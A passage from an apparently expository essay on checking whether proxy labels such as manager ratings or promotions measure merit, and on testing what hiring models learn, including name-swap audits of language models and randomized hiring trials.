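The two measures of skill correlate at 0.30, slightly more than different qualities measured by different methods (0.25 and 0.22), so the managers' ratings probably contain some information about skill. But their skill ratings correlate twice as strongly with their ratings of teamwork. The managers may be rating a general impression of each person, in which case a model trained on their skill ratings would mostly learn to predict that impression.

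Another possibility is that more skilled employees really do tend to be better at teamwork. The assessors' ratings of the two correlate at only 0.35, but random error in those ratings would make the correlation look weaker than it is. The firm could estimate this error by having two assessors independently rate some of the employees.

### Comparing people who have the same score

The researchers who examined the health-cost score found its fault by comparing Black and White patients with equal scores. Any organisation with a second outcome, W, can do the same for any two groups. It sorts people into narrow bands by model score, R, and compares the groups within each band. The warning sign is that the groups match on the label but not on the second outcome:

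E[Y | R, group 1] ≈ E[Y | R, group 2]  
E[W | R, group 1] ≠ E[W | R, group 2]

Suppose the firm with graduates from Northgate and Southgate adds experience and qualifications to its model. The new model gives 120 Northgate graduates and 80 Southgate graduates scores between 0.30 and 0.40, and 35% of each group were promoted. Blind grades of their work average 62 for Northgate and 70 for Southgate. If grades have a standard deviation of 15, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A better explanation is that Southgate graduates, who had fewer sponsors, needed stronger work to have the same chance of promotion.

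The first of the two lines matters as much as the second. If promotion rates also differed within the band, the model might lack a useful feature, and the comparison would provide little evidence about the label. The bands also have to be narrow, because otherwise one group may cluster near the top of each.

Kraus and Kern use a graph for the same purpose in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*. They plot a risk score against a single health measure, draw a separate line for each racial group, and look for a gap between the lines. The same graph can also compare groups that aren't demographic. An employer could compare sellers with rich and poor territories, and a publisher could compare papers from famous and unknown laboratories.

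A gap between the label and the second outcome doesn't show which of them is wrong. For example, the assessors might like the way Southgate teaches people to write.

### What three measures reveal

With a third measure, a firm can estimate how good each one is without ever observing merit. Suppose it has managers' ratings, promotions and blind grades of work samples. Rescale everything to have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and write each measure as

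Yⱼ = λⱼY\* + eⱼ

where λⱼ is the measure's correlation with merit and eⱼ is its error. If the errors are unrelated to merit and to each other, two measures correlate only because both depend on merit, so r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, r₁₃ = λ₁λ₃ and r₂₃ = λ₂λ₃. The other two λs then cancel out of

r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ = λ₁²

If ratings correlate with promotions at 0.42 and with work samples at 0.35, and promotions correlate with work samples at 0.30, then the squared correlation between ratings and merit is 0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30 = 0.49. The correlation itself, λ₁, is 0.7, and merit accounts for about half the variance in ratings.

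Suppose managers' favour affects both ratings and promotions and raises the correlation between them from 0.42 to 0.62. The estimates change, even though the measures are no better than before.

| Measure | True squared correlation with merit | Estimate when favour affects the first two |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's rating | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Promotion | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Blind work sample | 0.25 | 0.17 |

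The formula counts the shared favour as validity. It also makes the work sample look worse than it is, because the work sample doesn't contain the favour. A firm that dropped the measure that looked weakest would lose the only one its managers can't influence.

Three correlations can't expose the mistake, since there are also three unknown λs and some set of values will usually fit. A fourth measure can. If the errors are independent, then

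r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

A client survey that correlates with merit at 0.4 provides a fourth measure. Four measures can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives one product for each split. Without favour, all three products equal 0.084. With favour, the product that pairs the first measure with the second and the third with the fourth rises to 0.124, and the other two don't change. This suggests that the first two measures, or the last two, share something besides merit. The test can still miss a fault that affects all four measures, for instance if managers choose which work samples the assessors see and which clients get the survey.

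### Inferring the target

A measurement model estimates merit itself by treating it as a hidden variable and specifying how each label depends on it. In the example with independent errors, the best combination gives the rating about twice the weight of the work sample, with promotion in between. The combined score correlates with merit at 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the rating alone.

Kraus and Kern build such models for health, using several health and cost measures, and ask whether to use the same scale for every racial group. On a common scale, the same measurements always give the same health score. Separate scales allow a measure to mean different things in different groups, but they also remove any difference in average health between the groups. In their simulations, the common scale led to smaller errors within groups and better calibrated risk scores, but it won't always be the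 better choice. If managers consistently underrate Southgate graduates, a common scale keeps the unfair gap. Separate scales would remove it, but they would also hide a real difference if there were one. Kraus and Kern say the choice depends on the context and should not be based only on how well a model fits the data.

A firm that has only one kind of label can sometimes compensate with outside knowledge. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) predicts who has diabetes from records of who has been diagnosed. According to a study it cites, 29% of American diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 10% of each group had the disease, only 7.1% of the uninsured and 8.4% of the insured would have a diagnosis, and a model trained on diagnoses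 would wrongly predict that diabetes is less common among the uninsured.

Their model assumes that a person gets a diagnosis once the disease is severe enough, and that the threshold is higher for people without insurance. The researchers couldn't infer the thresholds from diagnoses alone, so they set them using the outside estimates. They checked the results against blood sugar measurements from the survey they used. Ordinary regression on diagnoses underestimated the risk for everyone, and adding insurance status as a feature made its predictions worse. The measurement model closely matched a regression trained on true disease status.

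Mikhaeil and colleagues also revisited the simulated example of policing and arrests, in which a feature can improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of offending. Their model predicted offending almost as well as a regression trained on the offending itself. But they had given it roughly correct values for two quantities that arrest records don't contain, including the link between neighbourhood and offending. When they supplied a wrong value for that link, the predictions were again biased by neighbourhood. Nobody knows the right value for real crime, and the researchers say that such predictions "hinge on untestable assumptions". They add that ordinary regression on arrests depends on similar unstated assumptions.

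### Three methods from 2026

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, adapt the idea of three measures to yes/no labels. Social scientists now often have language models label thousands of texts, then use the labels in statistical analyses. The method needs at least three imperfect labels for each text. Its key assumption is that the labellers' errors are independent once the true answer and the recorded features of the text are known. Two models may both make more errors on long texts, for example, as long as the analysis accounts for length.

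From how often each pattern of answers occurs, such as yes-yes-no, the method estimates every labeller's error rates. It then replaces each label X with a corrected value:

(X − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a labeller says yes to 80% of true cases and 10% of false ones, correcting for these error rates turns each yes into 1.29 and each no into −0.14. The corrected values average 1 over the true cases and 0 over the false ones, so they give correct averages, though they make no sense as verdicts on a single text. The full method multiplies the corrected values of different labellers together, in pairs and threes, so that small mistakes in the estimated error rates matter less.

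In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, with independent labeling errors, the researchers estimated how the tone of advertising differed between Facebook and television. When they used a majority vote of three labels, their 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 1.8% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the new method. They also tested the method on real labels that three language models had given to 1,412 complaints about Chinese officials. Its intervals contained the estimate based on expert labels 86% of the time, compared with 15 to 57% when using any one model's labels. This was still below the intended 95%, perhaps because the models' errors weren't fully independent.

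Three labels alone are too few to test the assumption. Three yes/no answers form eight patterns, and because their shares add up to 1, only seven of those shares are free to vary. Estimating the seven unknowns uses all of them. Four labels give fifteen free numbers for nine unknowns, and the six left over can reveal a poor fit. Egami and Shin recommend labellers likely to fail in different ways, such as models from different companies or people who haven't seen the other answers. For an employer, this would mean using a manager, a client and a blind assessor instead of three managers.

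*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far a biased record departs from the truth, using other measures that track the true outcome and that the bias doesn't affect. Its main example is storm and flood damage, which American counties report with varying care but which satellites observe in the same way everywhere. One neural network estimates the actual damage in each county from the satellite data. A second looks for signs of biased reporting, and the method then compares reported losses between counties that suffered similar damage. An employer might use repeat orders or equipment failures in the same way to estimate how much favouritism inflates the ratings managers give, provided managers don't influence which clients and machines employees get.

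The paper describes its estimates as accurate, but its tables are less favourable. When the researchers added a bias of 10 to artificial data, the average estimates ranged from about 7.6 to 9.2. When they added the same bias to data from two real social experiments, the estimates ranged from 6.5 to 7.8, and a true bias of 1 was estimated at 1.5 to 1.9. The rival methods mostly did worse on these two experiments. Subtracting the estimated bias would therefore remove most of a large bias but leave a fair amount behind.

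A firm that can observe the real target for some people has a simpler option. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe software that Meta uses to decide whether a quick measure can stand in for a slow or expensive one. It asks four questions:

- Do the cases with a known true outcome resemble the whole population?
- Does the proxy match the true outcome for individuals?
- Does it lead to the same overall conclusion, such as an average?
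- Does the relationship stay the same across periods, places or experiments?

Suppose managers' ratings average 70 across the whole staff, and a sample of staff who were also carefully assessed averages 72 on the ratings and 64 on the assessments. The firm can then estimate the true average as 70 + (64 − 72) = 62. This works only if the sample is representative, so a skewed sample has to be reweighted first. Meta tried to estimate how many accounts on a messaging service were scams, using expert reviews of accounts that mostly came from a queue of suspicious ones. Experts judged 31.9% of the reviewed accounts to be scams, but the figure fell to 3.0% after the sample was reweighted to resemble all accounts. With one candidate proxy, correcting for proxy error without reweighting would have given 10.7%. Three candidate proxies had looked good on the suspicious accounts, but on the reweighted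 sample the best found less than a third of the scams, and Meta rejected them all.

In another case, Meta wanted to know within days whether a change would affect how often customers failed to pay, which takes more than 60 days to show. It tested a model's predictions as a proxy. The predictions were poor for individual customers, but across 27 comparisons from past experiments, the predicted effect had the same direction as the real one 23 times, and the two were closely related (R² = 0.82). Darmon and colleagues approved the proxy for judging whether a change helped or hurt, but not by how much. (They altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality.) A hiring model has to rank individuals, so a proxy that is accurate only on average would not be good enough.

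### How wrong the label would have to be

A firm with no second measure can still do a sensitivity analysis by calculating how many wrong labels would overturn a conclusion. The firm in the first example promoted 90 of its 200 former interns and 160 of its 800 other employees, and might conclude that former interns are more often good at the work. If 50 of the former interns' promotions were undeserved, the remaining 40 would be 20% of the former interns, the same rate as for other employees. Errors in 5% of the 1,000 labels could therefore remove the whole difference.

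That is the worst case, in which every error is an intern promoted through favour. If the errors were instead good workers whom managers overlooked among the other 800, it would take 200 of them, or 20% of all labels. The firm therefore has to consider who could have benefited from mistakes as well as how many there were.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of calculation for tests of whether a model treats groups equally. In one example, a company trains a hiring model on performance reviews and then uses the same reviews to check the model's fairness. The user sets a limit on the share of wrong labels, and the software searches all causal models consistent with the data for the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure. The user then raises the limit until the range is too wide to support a conclusion.

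Small flaws in the data are often enough to undermine a finding that a model is fair. On a standard dataset about American incomes, the researchers trained a model to have similar error rates in each group. If up to 5% of the labels could be wrong and up to 5% of the population could be missing from the data, the upper bound on the difference in error rates reached the highest value possible, so the apparently fair model might be as unfair as the measure allows. Across 14 datasets, measures that compare outcomes among people with the same prediction were the most sensitive to such flaws. The least sensitive measure compares only how often the model selects people from each group and doesn't use the outcome.

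These are also worst cases, and extra assumptions can narrow the range. On records of American defendants, Fawkes and colleagues assumed that every recorded reoffence really happened, and that the chance of an offence going unrecorded didn't depend on other facts about the person. This let them calculate exactly how often the model missed people who went on to reoffend, however many offences had gone unrecorded. But the second assumption fails if police record a larger share of offences in some neighbourhoods than in others. The researchers warn that unrealistic assumptions create a false sense of security, and advise starting with as few as possible.

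### The regress objection

A sceptic could say that all these checks just replace one proxy with another. Blind grades of work samples are also a proxy for merit, since they leave out how someone copes in a crisis. The firm needs a third measure to check the grades, and then a fourth to check the third.

No calculation on the labels alone can guarantee that they measure merit. The three-measure formula shows how well each measure tracks whatever the three have in common, which will include self-confidence if all three reward it. Egami and Shin accept that anyone without true labels has to assume something about the errors in the imperfect ones.

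The second measure doesn't have to be better than the first, as long as it has different faults. The work sample helped to expose the favouritism in ratings and promotions even though it was a poorer guide to merit than either. Suppose a firm has many measures that each correlate with merit at 0.5. If their errors are independent, the average of ten correlates with merit at 0.88, and adding more measures can bring the correlation as close to 1 as the firm likes. If a quarter of the variance in every measure comes from the same favouritism, the average of ten correlates at only 0.67, and adding more measures can't raise it above 0.71. The regress of checking each measure against another is therefore serious only when the measures share a fault. Assigning sponsors or territories by lottery would prevent one such fault.

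The force of the objection also depends on how closely the target can be measured. A blood test comes close to settling whether someone has diabetes, so the regress soon ends. Nobody has a comparable test for how much crime a person commits. Jobs vary between these extremes. A lift-repair firm can see whether a lift breaks down again within a month, which is close to what it wants to know about the mechanic. A manager's work shows mostly in what other people do, so a firm has to judge it by several indirect measures and ask how much error in them would change its conclusions.

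## Testing what the trained model relies on

A firm can check its label as well as its records allow and still not know what rule its model has learned. Evaluators have five ways to check whether that rule relies on a confounder, such as the sponsors who made Northgate graduates seem better than Southgate graduates. Each can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

### Changing one item in the file

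The simplest test is to change one item in a candidate's file, leave the rest alone and score the file again. If the score changes, the model uses that item or something it infers from it. A changed score points to a confounder when the item has no bearing on the work but affects how others treat the person, as a name can.

Economists have long tested human employers by sending them fictitious résumés under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this method on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real entry-level vacancies in the United States. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They showed the models one candidate at a time and asked whether to offer a phone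 interview, yes or no.

Only the pairs that got different answers affect the result. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, said yes to just the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and to just the Black-named candidate in 443, which gives a gap of

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

An earlier field experiment at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

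An audit that compares only group averages can miss many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving an average gap of only 3.0 points. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports the same kind of instability in nearly a million résumé summaries by language models. Using a different name changed how favourably a summary described the same facts, but did not consistently favour any group.

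The format of the question can also change the model's answer. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The choice between asking the model to rate applicants and asking it to rank them mattered about as much as the names did. An employer should therefore run the test with the same instructions and output format that it uses for real applicants.

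Names are an easy case because everyone agrees that they don't affect how well someone works. If an evaluator changes "Northgate" to "Southgate" in the earlier example, the score falls from 0.34 to 0.18. The drop shows that the model uses the school, but not whether Northgate graduates are better at the job. The test can also miss the model's reliance on the school if the file still mentions the Northgate rowing club and a Northgate prize. A more complex model's score may then hardly change, because those items still indicate where the applicant studied. The evaluator should therefore change related items together as well as one at a time.

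### What explanation tools leave open

Explanation tools rank features by how much they estimate each one contributes to a model's scores. This helps an evaluator decide which items to edit. But the tools work from the model and its inputs, neither of which contains a measure of merit. In the earlier example with ability T and opportunity Z, a model trained on promotions scores applicants by T + Z. An explanation tool would correctly give each feature half the credit, although merit depends only on T.

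A feature's rank also depends on what else is in the model. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) imagines a bank that predicts loan defaults from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint bank accounts they have. Each feature explains half the variation in defaults. When a statistician adds marital status, the contribution of both features drops to zero, because they predicted default only through their link with divorce. The original ranking accurately described the first model but didn't show that both features were proxies for divorce.

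### Comparing people who had the same manager

If a model has learned to predict who gets a good manager, its scores should not predict success among people with the same manager. To test this, a firm could divide 200 recruits between two managers and later compare promotions with the model's scores within each group. The same reasoning applies to people with the same sponsor or first assignment.

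| Manager | High scorers promoted | Low scorers promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Baker | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Both | 42 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

Across the firm, people with high scores are promoted much more often. Within each team, however, the scores don't predict promotion. Half of Ahmed's team and a tenth of Baker's get promoted, whatever their score. This suggests that Ahmed is good at getting people promoted and that the model has learned to recognise recruits who are likely to join his team.

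But exactly the same table could arise if managers had no influence on promotions. Suppose half of the able recruits are promoted and a tenth of the others. Half of the recruits are able, including 80 of the high scorers and 20 of the low scorers, and Ahmed takes all the able ones. Everyone on his team is then able and nobody on Baker's is, so the scores don't predict promotion within either team. The model tracks ability rather well in this case, but the test would lead the firm to discard it.

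The comparison is therefore only as reliable as the firm's knowledge of how people got their managers. If recruits joined whichever team had a vacancy that week, the first explanation is more likely. If managers pick people by ability, as sponsors did in one version of the Northgate example, the second is more likely. To check, the firm can give recruits a blind-graded exercise before they join a team and see whether the grades predict which manager they get.

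Employees who share a manager may not be treated equally either. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, notes that minority employees may get lower ratings where few managers share their background. A score that still predicts promotion within a team may be predicting who gets on with the manager.

### Changing the office, period or employer

A predictor that depends on a local advantage should fail where that advantage is missing. Northgate graduates, for instance, should lose their lead in an office where both schools' graduates find sponsors equally often. The evaluator trains the model on the old offices, tests it in the new one, and looks for predictors that no longer work.

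The value of some predictors of merit also varies from place to place. Fluent Portuguese may help someone do a job in Lisbon but not the same job in Leeds. It also depends on what else the employer knows about a candidate. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) used past data on 4,372 candidates to predict who would pass a final interview. Adding the report of an earlier interview by an AI system raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates, but only from 0.78 to 0.86 for others, probably because junior candidates' short résumés give less information.

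A test at a second company can also miss a confounder that both companies share. If Northgate graduates hold senior posts at most large employers, attending Northgate will predict promotion at those employers, and the test will seem to confirm that attendance reflects merit. The test is most useful where opportunities are allocated differently, such as at a company the firm has just acquired or in the years after the firm began assigning sponsors by lottery.

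Firms also need to repeat these checks. In *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, a review of ways to reduce bias in hiring models, Hickman, Huynh and colleagues (2024) warn that a model's properties can change after an employer starts using it. If the employer buys in a language model, the supplier may also change the model itself. The 2023 OpenAI model that Gao and colleagues tested favoured White names, the 2024 version favoured Black names, and the 2026 version favoured neither.

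### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that opportunity could affect but merit could not. Epidemiologists use the same idea. If people who got a flu vaccine also break fewer legs, the vaccine can't be the reason, so they were probably healthier or more careful to begin with.

For salespeople, a good negative control is their territory's sales in the year before they took it over, which their skill could not have affected. Suppose recruits with high scores sell an average of $1.3 million in their first year and those with low scores sell $1.1 million. If the same territories averaged $1.2 million and $1.0 million the year before, the whole $0.2 million difference existed before the recruits arrived, and the model seems to have learned who gets the rich territories.

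This test can mislead in the same way as the comparison within teams. Merit can't change a territory's sales from last year, but it can affect who gets that territory. If the firm gives its best territories to the recruits who did best in training, a model that tracks merit will also predict last year's sales. Finding no such link rules out only one kind of opportunity, so a model that doesn't predict who gets a rich territory might still predict who finds a sponsor.

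An evaluator can also check whether scores vary with something that can't affect merit. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool assess recorded interviews with applicants for technology jobs. The recruiters' scores varied systematically over the working day, while the tool's stayed stable. The time of scoring can't affect an applicant's merit, so the recruiters' scores must partly reflect something else. The tool passed this check, but the check doesn't detect errors that stay constant throughout the day.

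### Selecting at random and measuring the work

All these tests use either records of people the firm has already chosen or no outcomes at all. A firm learns more by collecting new records on applicants who meet the basic requirements, and it can do this by hiring some at random from the model's top choices and some at random from the rest. It then gives everyone the same support and has assessors grade their work without knowing which group they came from. If the model's choices win more promotions but do no better work, the model has learned to predict something other than merit.

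The equal support is essential, because otherwise Northgate graduates would again find more sponsors once they arrived.

An early experiment comes close to this design. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a large company that had trained a model on past applications for software-engineering jobs, labeled by whether the company had made an offer. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of these got an interview automatically, and recruiters screened the others as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

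The recruiters interviewed about 50% of the candidates in their half. In the other half, about 80% had interviews and the rest withdrew. The extra 30% were people the model chose and the recruiters would have rejected. Of these, 37% passed the interviews and got offers. They were 14% more likely to get an offer than candidates whom both the model and the recruiters chose, and 18% more likely to accept. The draft reports that they also did better than candidates chosen only by the recruiters, but leaves the size of that difference blank.

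Offers were also the training label, so this result could mean that the model had learned what interviewers like. More useful evidence comes from the job itself, where these candidates added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day. Lines of code are still a proxy, because a good programmer may solve a problem in fewer lines and some projects need more code than others. But interviewers don't control the figure, the company didn't reward it, and colleagues reviewed each contribution, which would discourage padding. The comparison covers only people who passed the interviews and took the job.

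Cowgill argues that a model trained on recruiters' decisions could improve on them because the recruiters were inconsistent. They sometimes interviewed people of a kind they usually rejected, which gave the model evidence about those people, much as deliberate exploration does. But in Cowgill's theory, if the firm unfairly marks down one group's results by more than a certain amount, no amount of inconsistency in selection will correct the bias.

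The experiment also shows why such trials need to be blind. Recruiters who didn't know the model's recommendations would have interviewed 60% of the applicants it chose, excluding those who withdrew. Recruiters who knew the recommendations agreed with 85% of them. Cowgill also warns against judging a model by its weights. A model can penalise inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if the recruiters it replaces penalise inexperience more. In the experiment, a feature's weight and its effect on candidates' chances often had opposite signs.

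A later trial followed new loan officers at a microfinance company. In *Behavioral Measures Improve AI Hiring*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2025) trained an algorithm to predict who would earn a bonus in their first year. According to *Improving AI Hiring*, a summary of the research, adding survey questions about traits such as patience and attitudes to risk raised its accuracy from 65.1% to 69.7%. The company then hired some people on the algorithm's advice and others in the usual way. The algorithm's recruits were significantly more likely to earn the bonus when the comparison included only people still employed when bonuses were decided. That restriction could make the algorithm look better than it was if more of its weaker recruits had already left. Dargnies and colleagues describe its hiring as only "marginally more efficient" than the managers'.

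The bonus was both the training label and the main outcome, so the trial shows that the algorithm can predict bonuses for new applicants but not that bonuses measure good lending. *Finding the best employees* (2021), the plan the researchers registered before the trial, also listed the size and risk of each officer's loan portfolio. Those measures would be a better check on the label, because an officer's loans can go bad after the bonus is paid.

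Other recent experiments test a different use of AI, interviewing candidates. Aka and colleagues randomly decided which recruiters saw a report of each candidate's AI interview. Of the candidates those recruiters shortlisted, 46% passed a final interview with a manager who didn't know about the report, compared with 29% of those shortlisted by recruiters who had only résumés and a résumé score. Passing an interview is still a proxy for merit, and the researchers had no data on job performance. In a second experiment, they checked LinkedIn five months later and found a new job on the profiles of 23% of those who had passed the AI interview and 21% of those who had failed it. Finding a job depends on how hard someone is looking, so this isn't a good measure of merit either, but the small difference gives no independent support for the AI's assessments.

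In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) followed recruits into their jobs in an experiment with 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer-service work. An AI voice agent interviewed some applicants and human recruiters interviewed the others. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days. Those hired were no less productive. But human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, so the trial tests whether AI can gather useful information, not whether a trained model can choose the right people. Garlick et al. (2026) are studying something closer to that question in *Hiring on Soft Skills or Qualifications*. They plan to measure retention, performance and wages after a jobs platform changed the weights in its recommendation algorithm.

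### Equal selection rates and deleted attributes

Developers often check whether a model selects from different groups at similar rates, rather than testing what it relies on. The usual standard is the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. For example, if a model selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of White applicants, the ratio is 74% and the model fails. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that US agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate. It has never been the legal definition of discrimination. It also ignores sample size. A firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women fails. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed in the other direction.

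Even a reliable comparison of selection rates would not validate a label, because it doesn't measure how people perform. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group would be good at the work. A model that selects the 20 men and 20 women with the best connections gets a perfect ratio of 1. If connections have nothing to do with ability, about 20 of the 40 will be good at the job, the same as if they had been picked at random. The 1978 guidelines don't require a validity study from an employer whose test has no adverse impact on any group, so a firm with a good ratio may not have to check its label.

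A bad ratio doesn't prove the label is wrong either, because groups of applicants can differ in qualifications. Hickman and colleagues note that under professional standards, unequal outcomes are a reason for closer scrutiny, not proof of bias.

Deleting race or sex from the data is also no guarantee, because other features carry the same information. Fagan's bank could drop marital status and still penalise divorced people through surnames and joint accounts. Fabris and colleagues give the examples of names and languages, which can indicate a migration background, and of voices in video interviews, which can indicate gender. Even the wording of a résumé can give away a person's identity after an employer has removed the obvious details, according to research on nine language models cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

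Fagan suggests removing such proxies whenever the model loses no accuracy without them. This is a sensible minimum for preventing discrimination, but accuracy here means how well the model predicts the label, which is promotion. Northgate helps predict promotion, so the rule would let the firm keep it.

### Where to start with limited data

Editing files should come first, since it requires no outcome data and anyone who can run the model can do it in an afternoon. An explanation tool can suggest which items to edit. The evaluator then has a short list of features that strongly affect the scores and might reflect opportunity.

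The evaluator should then ask how the firm assigns managers, territories and sponsors, because the answer determines which of the other tests will be informative. A negative control is usually the next easiest test, since it may need only one old record per person, such as a territory's earlier sales. After that, the evaluator can test the model in another office or period, if the firm has one where opportunities differed. Comparisons within teams need many people per manager, so they normally come later, but a firm that assigns recruits to managers at random should run them earlier.

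The random trial comes last because it costs the most, though it provides the most direct evidence. If grades of people's work have a standard deviation of 15 points, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5% level is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / d²

That is 55 people per group for a difference of 8 points and about 220 for a difference of 4. A firm that hires a dozen people a year can't run such a trial on its recruits. It could instead pay 55 applicants the model ranks highly and 55 it doesn't to complete the same work sample, and have assessors grade the results blind. A few hours' work is a poorer guide to merit than a year in the job, but the firm would get grades for people it would otherwise have rejected unseen.
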